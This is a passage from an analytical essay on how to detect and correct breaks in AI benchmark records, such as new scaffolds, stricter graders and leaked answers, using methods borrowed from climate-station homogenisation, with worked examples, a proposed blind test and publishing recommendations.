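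As a first check, analysts can leave out the weakest surviving model and predict its new score from the others. A large error would be a clear warning, but a small one would be little evidence that the predictions hold for much weaker models. An open-weight model from the missing years would be a better test.

Rerunning only former record-holders creates another bias, because a record score is usually partly luck. If five models are equally good and each score has an independent run-to-run error of 0.1 logits, the best of the five scores will be about 0.12 too high on average. Suppose the new scaffold adds 0.3. Evaluators who rerun the winner with the new scaffold and compare the result with its published score will find a gain of only about 0.18. Subtracting 0.18 from later scores leaves 0.12 logits of false progress. Rerunning the winner under both scaffolds avoids this error.

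### Importing another benchmark's drift

Analysts who can't rerun any old models may estimate the offset from a reference benchmark. If leaked answers are raising scores on that benchmark, the correction can carry the increase into the adjusted record, just as adjusting a rural weather station's record using stations in growing towns can add false warming.

Suppose benchmark A gets a stricter grader halfway through a two-year record, which lowers its scores by 0.3 logits. Benchmark B keeps the same grader, but contamination raises its scores by 0.2 logits a year. The midpoints of the periods before and after the change are a year apart, so contamination raises B's average score by 0.2 logits from the first period to the second. Compared with B, A seems to have dropped by 0.5 logits. Adding 0.5 to A's later scores to correct for this creates 0.2 logits of false progress and makes A's trend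 0.15 logits a year too steep, which is three quarters of B's drift.

With more breaks, the share increases. If breaks divide the record into K equal stretches and the analyst corrects each one against the same reference, then

corrected trend of A = (1/K²) × original trend within A's stretches + (1 − 1/K²) × trend of B

With four breaks, 96% of A's corrected trend comes from B, so the close agreement between the two records is not evidence that either is accurate.

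If the reference shares part of the break, the adjustment removes too little. Suppose a new scaffold raises A by 0.6 logits and the reference, B, by 0.4. The difference between A and B rises by only 0.2, so subtracting 0.2 from A's later scores leaves 0.4 logits of false progress. Lund and colleagues also warn that breaks are harder to detect when both records shift in the same direction or at nearly the same time.

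A contaminated reference exaggerates progress, while a reference whose grader gradually becomes stricter would hide some. Repeating the correction with another reference, preferably one with unpublished tasks and different maintainers, can reveal either problem, because the two estimates of the offset should agree if both references are sound.

### Better scaffolds for new models only

Evaluators can also change a record's purpose partway through. They may begin with a plain scaffold for every model, then decide to measure what the best available systems can do. If they test only new models with the better tools, the record combines older scores from a fixed protocol with newer scores meant to show the best performance evaluators can elicit.

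Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro differ by 9.5 points. If a later model were no better than Opus 4.5 but got the same benefit from running in Claude Code, a record that kept Opus 4.5's older score from the standardised scaffold would show all 9.5 points as progress. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* notes that papers present gains of only 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances.

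If scaffolds improve gradually, they make the trend too steep without creating a sudden step that a statistical test could find. For example, if each year's models get a scaffold worth 0.2 logits more than the previous year's, the trend will be too steep by 0.2 logits a year. Meng and colleagues point out that evaluators almost never run models released after September 2024 with scaffolds from before that date, so the scores alone can't separate improvements in models from improvements in scaffolds.

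Keeping each model's highest score has a similar effect when newer models have more scores to choose from. Suppose an older model is tested in one setting and a newer one in four equally good settings, and all the scores have independent errors of 0.15 logits. The newer model's best score will be about 0.15 logits too high on average.

Testing an old model with the new scaffold and a new model with the old scaffold would show how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Where that isn't possible, a test without a scaffold can help. Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench for this reason, since models write their solutions directly. Their result includes the effect of any additional reasoning that newer models do before answering, and it may not apply to agents on long tasks.

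### Looking only for surprising errors

A trend can be wrong even when every correction made to the record is right. Suppose that one year into a three-year record, a better scaffold raises scores by 0.4 logits, and a year later a stricter grader lowers them by 0.4 logits. The two changes cancel out in the slope, so an uncorrected trend of 1.0 logit per year is accurate. Correcting for only one of them would make it inaccurate.

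An analyst who expects slow progress may investigate the sudden rise, find the new scaffold and remove its effect, which lowers the trend to 0.82. Another analyst, who expects fast progress, may investigate the disappointing year, find the stricter grader and correct only for that, which raises the trend to 1.18. Both corrections are well documented, but the second estimate is more than 40% higher than the first.

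Software faults may go unnoticed for the same reason. *Position* describes an evaluation program that recorded every failed script as a success because of a mismatch between two of its parts. People who expected high scores would have had little reason to investigate.

Even analysts who look for every break have to choose between defensible methods. If five methods give trends with independent errors of 0.1 logits a year, always choosing the highest adds 0.12 to the trend on average, and always choosing the lowest subtracts as much. Methods that use the same data usually make similar errors, which reduces this bias but may give a false impression of agreement.

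Williams and colleagues addressed this problem by reporting the results of 100 versions of their algorithm. When they ran 500 versions on one artificial network, they found that 100 might understate the range of possible trends by about 25%. They also cite earlier research showing that the version with the most consistent results across time and place isn't necessarily the most accurate. An analyst who chooses the correction that makes several AI benchmarks agree best could be misled in the same way.

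Analysts can also make a trend look stronger or weaker without changing any scores, by choosing a different comparison period, and they can find reasonable arguments for either result. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the estimate falls to about 1.5. But a comparison with the years before April 2024, when Epoch AI's index rose more slowly, would give a higher figure.

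Selective correction can push the trend in whichever direction the analyst expects. The analyst can check for it by listing every changelog entry and marking the ones they investigated. If nearly all the marked entries coincide with sudden rises, or nearly all with disappointing results, the analyst should examine the other entries just as closely before calculating a trend.

### The cost of not adjusting

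Leaving the scores alone is also risky. Drawing an uncorrected trend line across a break means assuming that the offset is exactly zero, which may be less plausible than any of the proposed corrections. In the tests on artificial American networks, not adjusting would have been worse than adjusting, although those networks had thousands of stations and AI records have far fewer neighbours to compare them with.

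Analysts can also mark the break without claiming how the scores on either side compare. They can then estimate a common trend by fitting two parallel lines, one to each part. This removes the bias from a constant offset, but it discards the information in the difference between the two parts. If the break is in the middle, only a quarter of the original sum of squares in the slope formula remains, so the standard error doubles.

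Suppose a record has twelve quarterly scores that vary around the trend by 0.2 logits, and a new scaffold adds 0.7 logits halfway through.

| Treatment of the break | Bias in the trend | Standard error of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Leave a gap and fit parallel lines | 0 | 0.14 |
| Subtract an offset with a standard error of 0.045 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Subtract an offset with a standard error of 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 |

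*Effects on the estimated trend over three years, in logits per year.*

Ignoring the break gives a precise but badly biased trend. A good overlap run, like the earlier one with five anchor models, removes the bias with almost no loss of precision. But if the offset has a standard error above about 0.23 logits, subtracting it gives a less precise trend than leaving a gap. In principle, a statistical model that includes both the estimated offset and its uncertainty can do at least as well as either method, but this depends on an accurate estimate of the uncertainty, which is hard to get from a few unrepresentative anchors.

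### When a gap is better

An uncorrected record with a marked gap is better than a corrected one when the offset is mostly guesswork. This happens when no suitable model has run under both set-ups and every possible reference may share the break, when the missing models are much weaker than any of the anchors, or when a new scaffold arrived with a new generation of models and nobody can run the old generation under it. A marked gap is also better when the new set-up measures a different skill or the old grader gave almost every answer the same score.

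A correction may add nothing for readers who only want to know which systems were ahead at a given time. Ndzomga used a subset of tasks to predict full Online Mind2Web scores for systems with an unfamiliar scaffold. The predictions were less accurate than assigning every system the average score, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores stayed above 0.90.

Evaluators have little reason to leave a gap when they can regrade stored answers or rerun nearly all the old models, or when they can calculate the effect of a known fault, such as a grader that rejects every answer to a set of questions. Even an approximate correction may be worthwhile if the break is much larger than the uncertainty about its size.

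A gap can introduce its own bias if people fill it without saying so. At Utqiaġvik, NOAA withheld the flagged months because the stretch was too short to correct with confidence. The regional analysis then relied on other stations, which had warmed less. An average of frontier AI scores would have the same problem if it left out the newest models because their results were hard to compare. According to Arndt, NOAA keeps the original readings permanently, so it could restore the missing months later, and it planned to loosen the algorithm north of 65° latitude.

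Deciding whether a model is dangerous often requires comparing scores from before and after a change in the evaluation. Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 2.0 logits under the old scaffold. Its latest model scores 2.4 under the new scaffold, which could plausibly raise scores by anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The model's score on the old scale is then between 1.7 and 2.3, so it may or may not have crossed the threshold. Reporting only the middle value of 2.0 would make the result seem more certain than it is, and marking a gap in the record would leave the developer without an answer. If the old scaffold still works, running the new model under it is the most direct way to find out.

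## How should an adjusted evaluation record be tested and published?

Evaluators can't check an adjusted AI record against the true scores, because nobody knows what a withdrawn model would have scored under a scaffold written two years later. They can instead test their adjustment methods on simulated records with known answers, as climatologists do. No such test appears to exist for AI evaluation histories, so the design proposed below adapts the climatologists' test.

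### A blind test for AI records

*A framework for benchmarking of homogenisation algorithm performance on the global scale* (Willett, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes a blind test planned for the International Surface Temperature Initiative, which had collected about 32,000 station records. Each simulated temperature is the sum of the station's seasonal cycle, the long-term climate trend, regional variations such as El Niño, and local variations. Adding a measurement error, d, to the clean record produces the record that participants receive.

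An AI version could generate each score as

logit score = slope × (capability − difficulty) + model's particular strengths + d + noise

The designer chooses how capability changes over time, such as by steady growth, accelerating growth, or one large jump. Simulated developers release models at irregular dates, and each developer's successive models resemble one another. Most model-benchmark pairs should have no score, as in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

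The designer should take the most care with the particular strengths, because they largely determine how noisy the difference series is. Willett and colleagues make the same point about local variations in temperature. The designer should estimate these strengths from real runs under one fixed protocol. Otherwise, differences between scaffolds will end up in data that is meant to be clean.

The designer then plants measurement changes of several kinds:

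| Planted change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| New scaffold | Adds 0.4 logits on average, but more for some models than others |
| Stricter grader | Lowers all later scores by 0.3 logits |
| Corrected edition | Removes questions that rejected every answer, so strong models gain most |
| Leaked answers | Raises scores a little more with each generation |

*Possible measurement changes for a simulated AI record.*

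Some of the breaks should coincide with real jumps in capability, and some should affect every benchmark at once. Participants also receive a changelog. Willett and colleagues recommend that it list only some of the real breaks and include some changes that had no effect. They also recommend including one simulated world without breaks, to show whether a method does more harm than good. In the AI version, this world should contain real jumps in capability, because methods are most likely to remove progress there.

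AI evaluators can rerun old models, so the test should let participants request a limited number of reruns, but only of models that their simulated developers haven't withdrawn. This would show which choices of anchor models work best. The test also needs hundreds of random versions of each kind of record, since a method can easily succeed or fail by luck on a record with ten models.

Willett and colleagues illustrate how to score break detection, using a 26-year record with 52 possible break dates and seven real breaks. A method that finds five of the seven to within three months has a hit rate of 71%. If it also reports three breaks that don't exist, its false-alarm rate is 3 out of the 45 dates without a break, or 7%. Short AI records need a stricter rule about dates. A break in a record of ten models can fall in only nine places, so if the scorer accepts an error of one place either way,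 a random guess will count as a hit almost a third of the time.

For the trend, Willett and colleagues propose measuring how much of the error a method removes:

trend recovery = (adjusted trend − recorded trend) / (true trend − recorded trend)

If the true trend is 1.0 logit a year and the record shows 1.4, an adjusted trend of 1.1 is a recovery of 75%. An adjusted trend of 0.9 is a recovery of 125%, which is an overcorrection, and 1.5 is −25%, which means the adjustment moved the trend in the wrong direction. The measure becomes unreliable when the planted breaks cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero, so the scorer should also report the adjusted trend's error in logits a year.

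Participants should also give a 95% interval for each trend. When a shared break coincides with a real jump and reruns are impossible, the best answer is a wide interval, so a test that scored only the central estimate would reward lucky guesses.

Willett and colleagues wanted most of the simulated worlds to stay secret until everyone had submitted results, and some to be open from the start so that developers could practise. They suggested a new round every three years, because methods can become tuned to a set of worlds even before anyone publishes the answers. AI evaluators change their set-ups so often that a yearly round would probably suit them better.

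### Ten, thirty or a hundred models

Some of the results are predictable. Suppose a new scaffold adds 0.38 logits halfway through a record, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro. The analyst compares the record with one unaffected benchmark, and the difference between the two has independent noise of 0.3 logits. Alexandersson's test would then perform roughly as follows.

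| Models in the record | Chance of finding the break, date unknown | Chance of finding it, date in the changelog | Standard error of the estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 42% | 0.19 |
| 30 | 62% | 92% | 0.11 |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 0.06 |

*Approximate performance at a 5% false-alarm rate, with offsets in logits.*

With ten models, searching for breaks hardly helps. The test misses most of them and usually flags a break only when its estimated size is at least 0.7 logits. If the true offset is 0.38, subtracting 0.7 leaves an error of 0.32 in the other direction, almost as large as the original error.

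If the changelog gives the date of the break, the analyst can subtract the estimated offset whether or not it is statistically significant. This reduces the typical error as long as the standard error of the estimate is smaller than the break. Here the standard error is half the size of the break, even with ten models.

Adding more models doesn't help if the reference benchmark is unsuitable. A hundred models from ten families may also give little more information than ten models, because models in the same family tend to share strengths.

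Reruns can matter more than the length of the record. In the earlier overlap run, five anchor models were enough to reach a standard error of 0.045 logits. A blind test should therefore vary five settings separately: the size of the breaks relative to the noise, the completeness of the changelog, the number of model families, the share of breaks that also affect the reference, and the number of old models still available. Based on the arithmetic, correction should help records of ten models only where they have logged dates or reruns. With 30 models, it becomes worthwhile to search for large undocumented breaks. With 100, most of the remaining error will probably come from breaks that also affect the reference.

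### What to save before changing the set-up

Evaluators should run the same models on the old and new set-ups before they retire the old one, while its software still works and developers still offer the old models. METR did this for some of the models it had evaluated when it replaced its task suite, though linking old and new scores precisely may require more than 20 models.

A fixed panel of open-weight models lets evaluators do overlap runs years later. Costa calls it a "sentinel panel" and lists it among his requirements for a better public record. If a panel model's score changes by more than chance would explain, the measurement must have changed, because the weights haven't. The software that runs the model is part of the measurement, so evaluators should save it too.

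Open-weight models are usually behind the frontier, so the panel provides little evidence about how a new scaffold affects the strongest models. The panel also can't detect contamination, because answers that leak today can't enter the training data of a model whose weights are already fixed. Its scores will stay the same while newer models' scores rise.

Evaluators should store full transcripts so that they can regrade old runs. Each transcript should include the prompts, the model's output, every tool call and its result, and the final answer. For coding tasks, evaluators should also keep the finished code and the computing environment, which they need to run new tests. Epoch AI has already regraded stored answers to FrontierMath. Regrading the same small set of answers every month would also show whether a hosted AI judge had changed without notice.

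The changelog should give the date of every change to the scaffold, prompts, tools, budget, grader, tasks and serving software, including changes that nobody expects to matter. Epoch AI publishes one for its benchmarks. It helps to make one change at a time. If a new scaffold and a larger budget are introduced together, readers can't tell which of them raised the scores.

### One scaffold and a fixed budget

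Evaluators can also avoid breaks, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI used the same simple ReAct agent for all its agentic tests, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two other tests, one of hacking and one of translating software into other programming languages. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them by their results. It then placed 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks.

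DeepSeek's own figures suggested that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. The model did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two with unpublished tasks. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a fault in its own set-up. Evaluators could run a similar check each time they rerun a fixed panel.

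Controlled conditions make CAISI's scores comparable with each other, but not with other organisations' scores. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. A chart that added CAISI's scores to another organisation's record would therefore have a break. A fixed budget may also start to limit newer models, and CAISI will then need overlap runs.

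### What to publish

A published record should let readers undo every correction. For each score, it should give the model, the test date, the version of the set-up, the raw score, the adjustment with its standard error, and the adjusted score. It should also show whether each adjustment comes from reruns, regrading or comparison with another benchmark. It should label estimated scores, as CAISI does when it marks DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking test as an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

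Costa would also require forecasters to state how much their sources depend on one another, and to specify in advance how they will check their forecasts after a measurement change. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons so that readers can see whether human task times are a good measure of difficulty for AI. METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

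Evaluators should report the trend under every defensible set of corrections, and write down the list of choices before they see the results. Six choices with two options each give 64 trends. A chart can show all of them, with a note on which choice changes the trend most. The share of the 64 trends above some value isn't the probability that the true trend is above it, because the combinations aren't equally plausible and they all use the same data.

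Some records contain scores that a company won't release. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It has so few links to public scores that the two scales aren't directly comparable, so outsiders can't try other corrections. The company or its auditor should do the alternative calculations and publish the trends. The auditor should also say what is missing, as METR did in its report on Anthropic with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

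### When progress may have doubled

The choice of corrections matters most near a threshold. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026, it said it had not reached that point. METR later judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR's own estimate from benchmark scores, 1.9 times the earlier rate, is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

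Corrections could decide such a case, as an invented example shows. A company's index rose by 15 points a year for two years, then by 31 points in the latest year. A software upgrade halfway through the first two years added 2 points to all later scores, and a new scaffold halfway through the latest year added about 3 more. By the earlier formula, the upgrade inflated the old trend by 1.5 points a year, and the scaffold inflated the new trend by 4.5.

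| Corrections | Earlier rate | Latest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 31.0 | 2.07 |
| Earlier upgrade only | 13.5 | 31.0 | 2.30 |
| New scaffold only | 15.0 | 26.5 | 1.77 |
| Both, using all anchor models | 13.5 | 26.5 | 1.96 |
| Both, using only the strongest anchors | 13.5 | 28.0 | 2.07 |
| Both, using only the weakest anchors | 13.5 | 25.0 | 1.85 |

*Invented rates of progress in index points a year. The strongest anchors gained 2 points from the new scaffold and the weakest gained 4.*

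The first three rows show how sensitive the answer is, but they are not defensible estimates because both changes are well documented. The choice among the last three depends on which anchors best represent the latest models. The strongest anchors are probably the most similar to those models, but there are fewer of them.

Suppose the upgrade offset has a standard error of 0.5 points and the scaffold offset has a standard error of 1 point. The main estimate of 1.96 then has a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.2, even if we ignore other noise. Reducing the scaffold offset's standard error from 1 point to 0.25 would take about 16 times as many similar anchors, and the interval would still run from 1.84 to 2.08.

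The company should report that progress was about twice as fast as before, that reasonable corrections give ratios from 1.85 to 2.07, and that it can't tell from the data whether it crossed the threshold. It shouldn't report only that 1.96 is below 2. It also needs a rule, written in advance, for results this close. If the threshold is meant to have safeguards ready in time, the safer rule is to act unless the evidence clearly puts the ratio below 2, although the company will then sometimes take precautions early.

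The definition of the threshold can matter as much as the corrections. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's index in several ways. One version, which leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models, has a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A year that included the jump could contain two years of progress at the earlier rate, even though the slope after the jump is well below double the earlier one. The definition therefore has to specify whether a jump counts.

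It also has to say whether all acceleration counts or only the part that AI causes. Infobae reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI. That share is open to dispute, because the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have had the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had in 2024, a year later.

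### A consistent record of the wrong tasks

A record can be free of breaks and still be a poor measure of how well AI does the work people care about. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

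Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length. METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about 4 and 3. The benchmark time horizons are also predicted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly. However, Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the unadjusted gap is larger.

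Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and company data have their own measurement problems. As models improve, staff may give them messier work, which would hold down the success rate even on tasks of the same length. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports, so joining figures from the two may create a break.

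METR warns of a similar problem with its estimate for Anthropic. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Evaluators can't detect this by comparing benchmarks with each other if all of them consist of such tasks. They would need an outside reference, such as a fixed sample of real work that experts grade the same way each year.
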